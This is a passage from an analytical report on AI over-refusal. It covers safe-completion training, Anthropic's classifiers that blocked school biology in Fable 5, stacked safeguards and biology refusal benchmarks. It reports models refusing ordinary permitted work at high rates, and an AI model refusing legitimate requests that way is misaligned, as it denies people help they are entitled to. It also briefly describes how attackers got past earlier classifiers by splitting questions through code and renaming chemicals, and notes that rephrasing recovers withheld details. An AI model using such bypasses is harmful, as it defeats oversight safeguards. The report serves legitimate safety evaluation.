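| Refused: database queries | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| Refused: OR-Bench hard set | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Let through: harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

The matched examples eliminated most false refusals of maths and database queries, where words such as "drop" and "inject" have an innocent technical meaning. They helped less on the OR-Bench prompts, which are designed to sound harmful. The matched examples also raised the miss rate from 1.4% to 8%. Less closely matched rewrites brought the miss rate down to around 4% but raised refusals of everyday requests to 55–60%.

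No leading commercial model refuses most school maths, so the experiment started with a more severe problem than those models have. It used small open models and counted refusals by keyword, which carries the same risk of error as in the competition study. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the effect also appeared in a second model and with two other training methods.

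*FalseReject* provides matched examples on a larger scale, with about 15,000 training prompts across 44 sensitive subjects. One language model writes a prompt that sounds dangerous but isn't, and another checks whether it is unsafe. Several models then try to answer it, and the prompt is kept only if at least one refuses and a final check finds it harmless. Each training response describes the harmless and dangerous readings of the prompt, answers the harmless one in detail and warns about the other.

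Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on general examples alone and then on a mixture with about 10% from *FalseReject*. The share of harmless test prompts that got a useful reply rose from 57.4% to 98.8%, but those prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. On OR-Bench's hard set, the share rose only from 44.6% to 64.7%, which is a better guide to how the method would work on requests that developers did not anticipate. The share of harmful requests handled safely on SORRY-Bench did not fall, going from 94.7% to 95.6%.

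The measure counts a cautious partial answer as a success, so the 98.8% could include a reply to the nurse that left out the dose.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Before OpenAI changed what its training rewards, its models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that small changes in wording can change that decision. They asked OpenAI's o3 model which battery, wire and current would set off a small firework charge from a distance, and it gave full specifications. When they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, it refused in one sentence.

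The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completion, first trains the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Then the model practises, and two automated graders score each reply from 0 to 1. One scores safety (s), meaning how well the reply keeps to OpenAI's written policy, and the other scores helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

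r = h × s

Suppose the policy restricts lethal doses, and consider some invented scores for replies to the nurse's question. A reply that gives the dose might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of how hospitals assess an overdose, with a pointer to the national guideline, might score 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour it. If the policy allowed the dose, the full answer would score 1.0 on both, and training would favour that instead. The method therefore produces better replies within a policy, but it can't correct a policy that is too strict for the person asking.

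Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. The reviewers found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of replies from GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, as safe, against 85% for o3, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. Safe-completion training also made mistakes less serious. On prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

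In the controlled comparison, most of the gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts, where explanations and some safe alternatives replaced bare refusals. Automated scores for these prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, while the gains for harmless and dual-use prompts were small. OpenAI's own staff conducted the study, its reviewers were not specialists in the subjects, and it does not report how often either version refused a legitimate request.

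GPT-5 did not give the firework specifications that o3 had supplied. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with the numbers left blank. That is sensible advice for a stranger, but it gives legitimate users, such as licensed display operators, less help than before, and the response might not be counted as a refusal.

Results from outside tests are mixed. GPT-5 refused 67% of prompts in the hard set of *Health-ORSC-Bench*, while the older GPT-4.1 refused 48%. The later GPT-5.4 did best of the 20 models on dual-use prompts in the test by Uppaal and colleagues, which scores a reply for helpfulness only if it is safe.

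The same test suggests that general answers may not be safer than direct ones. A language model acting as grader judged 58% of general answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When a model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task, the grader judged only 19% of the answers unsafe. Models may have given general answers to the riskier prompts, which would make those answers look worse than they are. Still, if the figures are roughly right, leaving out detail often makes answers less useful to experts without protecting anyone.

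Wording also affects whether a model replies safely. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models five versions of each dual-use request, all with the same meaning. All five replies were safe in 53% of cases and unsafe in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the outcome depended on the phrasing, so someone can often get a withheld detail by rephrasing the request.

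## Separate classifiers around frontier models, and the blocking of biology

Rewording a request can change whether a model answers it, so developers have reason to add a separate check. A safeguard classifier reads the same conversation as the model, and its developer can retrain it without changing the model. Anthropic long used such classifiers to block only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In June 2026, it used them to keep Fable 5 from answering most questions about biology and chemistry, including school-level ones.

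### How a constitutional classifier works

Anthropic calls its design a constitutional classifier, after the "constitution" of written rules that describe what the classifier should block and what it should allow. A language model writes example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifier on these synthetic examples. To change what the classifier blocks, the company rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. It does not have to collect examples of real misuse, which is rare. But if the rules omit a harmless use, the examples probably will too.

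*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described the first version, which had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. Attackers later got past both. Some scattered a harmful question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request.

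*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later version that uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. It checks the request first and then keeps checking while the model writes, so it can block an answer partway through. Anthropic compared the two designs with thresholds set so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in a public chatbot collection. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new design had about half as many per attempt, but with counts this small the difference could be due to chance.

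The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the old pair, so Anthropic put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. This first classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to the exchange classifier, which is the only one that can block. A harmless exchange is therefore blocked only if it triggers both, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low. If the system blocks 0.1% of all exchanges, the exchange classifier clears about 99 of every 100 it receives. However, a harmful exchange that the first classifier lets through never reaches the exchange classifier.

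In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe produces a total for each token (a word or part of a word) and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A single odd token could then get a whole answer flagged, so during training Anthropic averages the totals over a run of neighbouring tokens. Suppose that in a run of 16 tokens, one alarming token has a total of 8 and the other 15 have totals of −4. The alarming token alone would score 0.9997, but the average total is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which gives a score of 0.04. Averaging protects a harmless text with one alarming term, but it does little to protect a page of virology in which every sentence is technical.

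In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that the first version of the classifier raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The later version flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial that did not block anyone. If the 0.05% is a share of single exchanges instead of whole conversations, part of the improvement comes from the change of unit.

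Both figures include correct blocks as well as false positives. The classifiers behind the 0.38% had rules about dangerous chemistry, while the later system's rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such narrow rules affect few ordinary biologists, so neither rate can be used to estimate the rate for a classifier whose rules cover most of a science.

### The safety margin and the fallback

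A classifier's rules set out what it should block, and its threshold determines how wide a safety margin of other requests it also blocks. Anthropic explains that with a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company can adjust the margin for each model.

In an invented example, a classifier receives 1,000 dual-use biology requests and 10,000 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches 900 of the dual-use requests and blocks 200 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises those numbers to 990 and 3,000. The classifier then catches 90 more dual-use requests and blocks 2,800 more harmless ones, or about 31 more harmless requests blocked for each additional dual-use request caught.

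What happens to a flagged request partly determines how wide a margin a developer can justify. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker Claude model, originally Opus 4.8 and now Opus 5 for biology. The weaker model offers less help to somebody planning a weapon, and harmless users still get an answer. Under Elkan's rule, the threshold for flagging can be lower when a false positive does less harm.

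A weaker model can explain natural selection perfectly well, so a false positive matters little to someone asking about it. It matters more for research, as Anthropic's own tests suggest. In blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so this is a rough measure of what a biologist loses when a request to Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model.

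### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it described as an expanded version of its earlier ones. It said it had stopped blocking only a short list of weapons topics because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Such groups can present each step as an ordinary research task, so a rule that catches them must also catch much ordinary research.

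As evidence of the new ability, Anthropic described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. The models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained Mythos 5 for the task, but its newest models outperformed specialized protein software. Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The result supports concern about future models more than it shows that Fable 5 could help design a dangerous virus.

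Testers who asked more about science saw fallbacks more often than Anthropic's launch average of under 5% of sessions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran ten benchmarks of economically useful tasks and recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. It also cites another tester, Vals AI, which reported that the model refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

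Users soon posted examples. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude switched to Opus 4.8 when a Business Insider reporter asked about types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads online.

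Rules that cover most of biology would produce many of these blocks even without a keyword list, though the blocks look like the result of one. A question about types of cancer is a biology question, so blocking it was consistent with the launch settings. The question about misinformation concerns the media, so blocking it looks more like a misclassification.

Some reported blocks are harder to explain by the subject of the session. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The user had typed only "hello!" and the tool had read no files. Either the classifier reacted to text that the tool adds to a session, or it made an error unrelated to biology. Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on software for managing laboratories that do no research.

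Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates how active genes are from RNA sequencing data, and wanted to rewrite it from C++ into Rust. Earlier Claude models had helped with several similar rewrites. According to Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, Fable 5 immediately flagged a detailed plan for the work and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The plan was for translating existing code, but it was presumably full of words such as "transcript" and "RNA". Patro eventually completed the rewrite, though the block added some effort.

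### A test with 120 exam questions

Anecdotes show that blocks can happen but not how often. A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using the first 15 in each of eight subjects. Each question ran in a separate Claude Code session with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and software recorded whether the session returned an answer or a policy error.

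| Subject | Questions | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 43 (36%) |

The blocked questions included one on natural selection among giraffes and one on how many phases a mixture of three substances can have at equilibrium. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered all 120, so neither a fault in the set-up nor anything it treats as dangerous caused the blocks.

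The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. In the four subjects related to biology, chemistry or medicine, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%, and adding more philosophy questions would have lowered the overall rate. The most quoted comparison, that school biology was blocked more often than virology, is also the least certain. If the true rates in the two subjects were equal, a gap of four or more questions would still appear about 10% of the time. But since all 15 school biology questions were blocked, the true rate for that subject was very probably above 75%.

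The test treats every block as a false positive and the pattern as a misfire. Under Anthropic's launch settings, a block on a biology question was usually the intended result, even when the question was harmless. But the classifier applied this very broad rule unevenly, and the settings don't explain why it let through seven of the 15 medical questions and four of the 15 virology questions while blocking discussion of giraffes.

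The test's design also limits its findings. The questions were not a random sample, and exam questions differ from what people ask at work. The test used only one program, Claude Code, at one moment, and Anthropic can retune a classifier at any time. The page gives no date, but its comparison model is Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch, which suggests that the test came before the August update.

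The test also showed that the fallback did not always work. Claude Code returned an error instead of an answer from the weaker model. When a program runs several AI agents on parts of one job, such an error in one agent can halt the whole job. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports similar complaints from users, some of whose sessions stopped mid-task.

### The August update

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and outside experts. It generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and released it on 7 August. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was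 still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure for the cut in biology-related fallbacks came from Anthropic's own testing across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* used the same figure for a different measure, reporting that the classifiers fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose Fable 5 had produced 1,000 biology fallbacks a day at launch, half on elementary questions and half on research. An 85% cut in only the elementary ones would leave 75 of those and all 500 of the research ones, so total fallbacks would fall by 42.5%.

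Both statements can be true if nearly all the fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions. If the classifier blocks research requests as often as before, those requests made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. A virologist who asks only about virology could see almost no reduction under either measure.

The announcement of the 85% figure also gives no miss rate, so the figure could reflect a higher threshold, a better classifier or both. In the invented example of 1,000 dual-use and 10,000 harmless requests, two quite different updates would lead to the same announcement.

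| | Harmless requests blocked | Dual-use requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 3,000 | 10 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 450 | 60 |
| Better classifier | 450 | 10 |

Both updates in the lower rows cut false positives by 85%, but one misses six times as many dual-use requests as the other. In practice, reducing false positives can greatly increase misses. When Ovalle and colleagues raised Iris's threshold to halve its false positives, its misses nearly doubled.

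Anthropic says its new classifier is better at telling harmless from dual-use requests, which would correspond to the bottom row. It also says it checked that the classifier would "generally" still fire on harmful and dual-use research content. But it published no miss rate for the old classifier or the new one, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk. Publishing both classifiers' miss rates on the same set of harmful test requests would have been enough to compare them.

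The restrictions on research stayed in place through the next two releases. Anthropic kept the same biology restrictions with Fable 5.1 in September, and still sent requests about life sciences research and development to Opus models. It judged the model more capable than its predecessor but still below the next risk tier in its safety policy.

The new boundary also depends on the software around the model. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, tested Fable 5.1 on a benchmark called SpatialBench-Verified. The model refused 49.3% of the time when run through a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time when run through Claude Code. LatchBio also found that genomic tasks without interpretation, such as counting differences between a DNA sequence and a reference, were not blocked. A biologist may therefore get help counting the differences but not interpreting them.

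Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents strong biology safeguards as the condition for offering Fable to everyone. Biomedical organisations that want the fuller model must apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Early release and the biologists' objection

Anthropic's main defense of the broad launch classifier is that waiting to refine it further would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. Separating harmless from dangerous biology takes repeated rounds of training and testing, including tests against people trying to get around the classifier. The crude block let programmers, lawyers and analysts use the model while the company did this work.

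The fallback strengthens this argument. If Anthropic had delayed the release, biologists would have spent the summer using Opus 4.8. With the early release and a working fallback, they used Opus 4.8 for biology and Fable 5 for other tasks. Compared with a delay, the only drawback for biologists was the disruption of switching between models, such as interrupted sessions and prompts that had to be sent again.

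The August update came about two months after launch, including a couple of weeks when nobody could use Fable 5 because Anthropic had withdrawn it over US export controls. That roughly fits the delay Anthropic said it was avoiding. Avoiding that delay justifies a temporary block on harmless questions, but not the continuing block on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic intends the classifier to catch however well it works. Anthropic bases that block on its judgement that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to somebody making a weapon, meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere, and on how much harm would follow.

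Biologists object that the block affects the people the model could help most. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who mocked the launch restrictions: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Part of his complaint was about the separate limits on AI development. Patro objects, on more practical grounds, that a model is no use for research-level work in computer science if it rejects a routine programming job because of the job's subject.

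Anthropic's own claims strengthen the objection. In the launch post, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design around tenfold for its protein experts, and in August it called biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good. If those claims are right, a wrongly blocked drug designer loses far more than the hour of work assumed in the earlier example of a biologist and an outbreak. How much more is unknown, because the tenfold figure does not compare Mythos 5 with the Opus model that the designer can still use.

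But the same evidence also supports Anthropic's caution, because a model that greatly speeds up the design of useful proteins might also speed up the design of harmful ones. The objection is strongest for requests that resemble biology only in their wording, such as Patro's, since blocking those prevents little or no harm. For molecular design itself, the disagreement is over how much more Fable 5 would help a misuser than Opus 5 and other tools already do. Anthropic has tested this internally, but biologists outside the company can't check the results.

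### How false positives add up

Besides the biology classifier, Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for cyberattacks and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The model is also trained to refuse some requests itself. Any one of these safeguards can stop or divert a request, whereas in the two-stage design both classifiers have to flag an exchange before anything happens.

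Suppose one check flags 10% of harmless requests and another flags 0.1%. The system blocks at most 0.1% of harmless requests if both checks must agree, but at least 10% if either can block alone. When any of several checks can block alone and none changes how the others work, the combined false positive rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates. If the checks' errors are independent, the combined rate falls between those limits, as with the five 2% checks that together block about 9.6% of legitimate messages.

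Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured false refusals in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whenever a safeguard blocked a prompt or the model declined to answer.

| Set-up | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Model with no added safeguards | 8% |
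| Filter for unlikely text | 8% |
| Filter for odd characters and tokens | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 15% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 20% |
| Separate guard model | 26% |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 39% |
| All seven, adding up the separate results | 60% |
| All seven, if their errors were independent | 81% |
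| All seven, measured together | 83% |

The 60% is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused when each was tested separately. If their refusals were independent, the share would be 81%. It is lower because the safeguards often refused the same prompts. Some of that overlap comes from the model itself, which refuses 8% of the prompts even without a safeguard, and each safeguard's rate includes those refusals. If the model refuses the same prompts every time, counting them only once lowers the figure for independent errors to about 68%, which would mean that the safeguards' own mistakes overlap only a little.

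When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the whole stack, it refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Adding up each safeguard's separate refusals misses these because two of the safeguards change the model's input rather than only approving or blocking it. The system prompt changes the model's instructions, and the voting method replaces the user's prompt with slightly garbled copies. A model told to be careful may answer a clear question but refuse a garbled one that it would have answered without that instruction.

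The assembled stack refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests designed to sound harmful. Adding up the separate results would have predicted about 360 refusals. The over-refusal rate reached 100% with Llama 2, which refuses more readily.

These figures are a poor guide to how often Fable 5 refuses harmless requests, since no company would sell a chatbot that refused 83% of them. Vicuna is an old and weak model, the prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the system prompt was crude enough to cause 39% refusals by itself. The finding that safeguards can interact probably does apply to Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers mostly read text without altering it, so they may interact less than the system prompt and the voting method did. But a fallback changes the model in the middle of a conversation, and the weaker model also refuses some requests, so a biologist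 whose request falls back to Opus 5 can still be refused.

Developers often publish a rate for one classifier, such as the 0.05% for the later constitutional classifier. The rate for the whole product cannot be calculated from the rates for its parts, even if those are accurate. Measuring it requires testing the whole product with harmless requests from the field in question, as the biology benchmarks RefusalBench and BioTIER do.

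## Biology benchmarks of whole AI products

Between May and July 2026, researchers published four benchmarks that measured how often AI products refuse biology requests. They sent the requests through the programming interfaces that customers use and counted refusals from either the model or a filter around it, so the results often don't show which one caused a refusal. None tested Fable 5, which Anthropic retuned in August, but two tested Opus 4.8, the model that first handled Fable 5's flagged requests.

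### Matched prompts about protein design

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one protein-design task with three different targets. The benign target is a human protein. The borderline target comes from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use target is a toxin, or comes from an organism that requires the highest containment or is on the US list of select agents (pathogens and toxins under special legal controls).

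In one set of three prompts, the task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks tightly to a target protein. The benign target is EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs act on. The borderline target is a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use target is enterotoxin A, a toxin made by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The steps are the same in all three prompts: choosing a starting structure, designing the surface that will touch the target, and checking that the binder doesn't stick to other proteins.

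The prompts in this set are not perfectly matched, because the dual-use prompt asks for a tighter binder than the benign one does and labels the target a "select agent". A keyword filter could tell them apart without any understanding of biology, although Weidener and colleagues report that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier.

Each of 19 models received every prompt five times, and three other language models judged the replies.

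| Model | Benign prompts refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.9% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused at most 6% of the benign prompts, and the other six (four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6) refused more than 30%.

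The Claude models' refusals depended on the type of task as well as the target. When the target was a human protein, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict its structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. With borderline targets, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and every request of any other kind. The judges attributed 99.8% of the Claude refusals to a safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign of a filter that returns a few stock replies.

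A company that builds on a model can also change these rates through its system prompt. Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of the prompts on five models with different instructions. When the instructions ended "When in doubt, refuse", Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing almost none of the prompts to refusing 86.7%, which must include at least 60% of the benign ones. When the instructions vouched for the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. Students' claims of authorisation were also associated with more refusals in the cyber-defence competition. This part of the test had only 12 benign prompts and the confidence intervals overlap, so it is weak evidence that vouching for the user increases refusals, but better evidence that it doesn't prevent them.

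### Youden's J

A model can score well on dual-use prompts by refusing everything, or on benign prompts by refusing nothing. Weidener and colleagues therefore rank models by Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refuse every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.5 refuses 32.9% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refuses 76.6%, so their scores are 0.671 and 0.234. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, 0.787, although six models refuse more prompts overall. Kimi K2.6 refuses the most prompts overall and scores 0.038.

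The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 comes entirely from benign prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.5 had usually answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline, and did not become more willing to help with any prompt. It could not have improved on the dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them. The change may have had benefits that the test didn't measure, such as resistance to disguised requests, but researchers who work on human proteins still lost a good deal of access.

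J weights a percentage point of over-refusal and a percentage point of missed detection equally. A model that refused 23.4% of dual-use prompts and no benign ones would have the same J as Opus 4.7, although it would let through more than three-quarters of the requests that Opus 4.7 stops. Because J leaves out base rates and harms, an operator can't use it to choose between the two models.

J also depends on which prompts are used to represent dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 separate prompts that openly ask for something harmful and give no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those, compared with 17% of the dual-use prompts. Replacing the dual-use prompts with these 15 in the formula raises Gemini's J from 0.132 to 0.922 and moves it from eighth place to second. Gemini's behaviour would suit a developer that wants to stop obvious misuse and leave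 dual-use research alone, but it lowers J when the formula uses the dual-use prompts.

On its online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, Applied Scientific Intelligence computes J from the openly harmful prompts and calls it the paper's headline measure, but the paper mainly computes it from the dual-use prompts.

### BioTIER's three risk sets

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, define danger differently in *BioTIER*. They had 15 specialists with PhDs write 542 prompts by hand. The prompts are divided into three sets, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

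| Set | Prompts | Example of a subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Getting round the safety screening of DNA orders | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Why a virus grows worse after 25 rounds in cell culture | Verified researchers only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Telling antibodies from a vaccine apart from those left by infection | Everybody |

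A product gets credit for refusing prompts in the first two sets. Refusing to answer a virologist's question about a failing experiment therefore counts as a success, because the test treats the user as unverified. The second set makes up 37% of the prompts a product is supposed to refuse, so a product that refused all of the first set and answered all of the second would score only 63%.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of risky prompts (96.4%) and answered the smallest share of benign ones (76.3%). Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the risky prompts and answered 78.7% of the benign ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of risky prompts, 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, so by this measure over-refusal is largely confined to Claude. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 exam questions in the outside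 test of Fable 5 but refused more than a tenth of BioTIER's benign prompts.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes most of these refusals to errors of judgement on subjects close to dangerous ones. The paper's counts partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 benign prompts in at least seven of ten runs. Of these, 23 came from the 60 prompts that SecureBio had deliberately placed near the boundary, on subjects such as the history of bioweapons or how pathogens evolve. The other ten came from the 84 prompts on ordinary biology, including structural biology and stem cells, and that rate of about one in eight is still high for a student or a cell biologist.

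Four models took the test twice, once in May and again on 2 July.

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The prompts and grading were the same both times, so the products had changed even though their names had not. An interface filter produced none of Gemini's refusals in May but nearly all of them in July. The share of benign prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues conclude from Gemini's results that a developer can make a product safer without making it less useful.

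That is good evidence for questions like the ones in the benign set, but those tend to be short and conceptual, so they would rarely trigger a filter that reacts to practical instructions. Nobody tested the July version of Gemini on RefusalBench's design tasks, so the new filter's effect on laboratory work is unknown. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker and plans to add new models as developers release them, which should at least show when a product changes again.

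### Agents doing laboratory design work

Biologists increasingly use AI agents, which read files, run software and work through a task in many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard. One red-team task is an ordinary-looking request for help producing the protein described in an attached file, but the protein is a toxin.

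The 16 tested combinations of a model and the program that runs it, such as Claude Code, refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Claude Opus models refused the most of both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

The design of the test makes this result likely. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the red-team tasks avoid such words and hide the danger in the data, so a filter that checks the request will stop more of the routine tasks. The result shows that the filters respond mostly to wording, not that these products are more likely to help an open attacker than an honest researcher. Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task, only that refusing one applies a stricter standard than that of the journals that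 published the work.

Biology benchmarks of whole AI products are most useful for separating refusals by the interface from refusals by the model. The interface blocked 40% of routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model declined another 4%. The 4% is not a fair measure of the model's caution, because the blocked tasks never reached it. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* acknowledges that the benchmark could not separate the classifiers' performance from that of the rest of the system.

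Staff at two biotechnology companies, LatchBio and American Wetware, helped write the benchmark. Both companies have an interest in fewer refusals. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says of using frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration."

SecureBio has no such commercial interest, and its researchers recorded similar refusals in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) while testing how well agents perform three laboratory tasks. The first is to split a DNA sequence into short fragments that can be ordered from a supplier and joined together, which is everyday work in molecular biology. The second is to disguise such fragments so that they pass a supplier's safety screening. The third is to program a liquid-handling robot.

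| Model | Fragment design refused | Screening evasion refused | Robot programming refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These products distinguished between the tasks. Three of them refused the screening prompt every time, even though it concealed its purpose. But they also refused a large share of the ordinary fragment designs. Those refusals mattered because Opus 4.6 made no errors in the designs it completed. Biologists who had up to five hours for the same task earned a third of the marks on average, although they had to write code instead of using their normal design software.

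Someone assembling a dangerous virus would also need to design fragments, so Liu and colleagues don't treat this step as harmless. They suggest giving different users different levels of access. Under that policy, some of the refusals in the first column would be correct for an anonymous user but wrong for a known laboratory.

### Why GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 score so differently

Across the benchmarks, Claude models refuse many legitimate biology requests and Grok 4.20 refuses few. Results for two other models differ sharply between benchmarks.

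| Model | Benign prompts refused in RefusalBench | Benign prompts refused in BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% |

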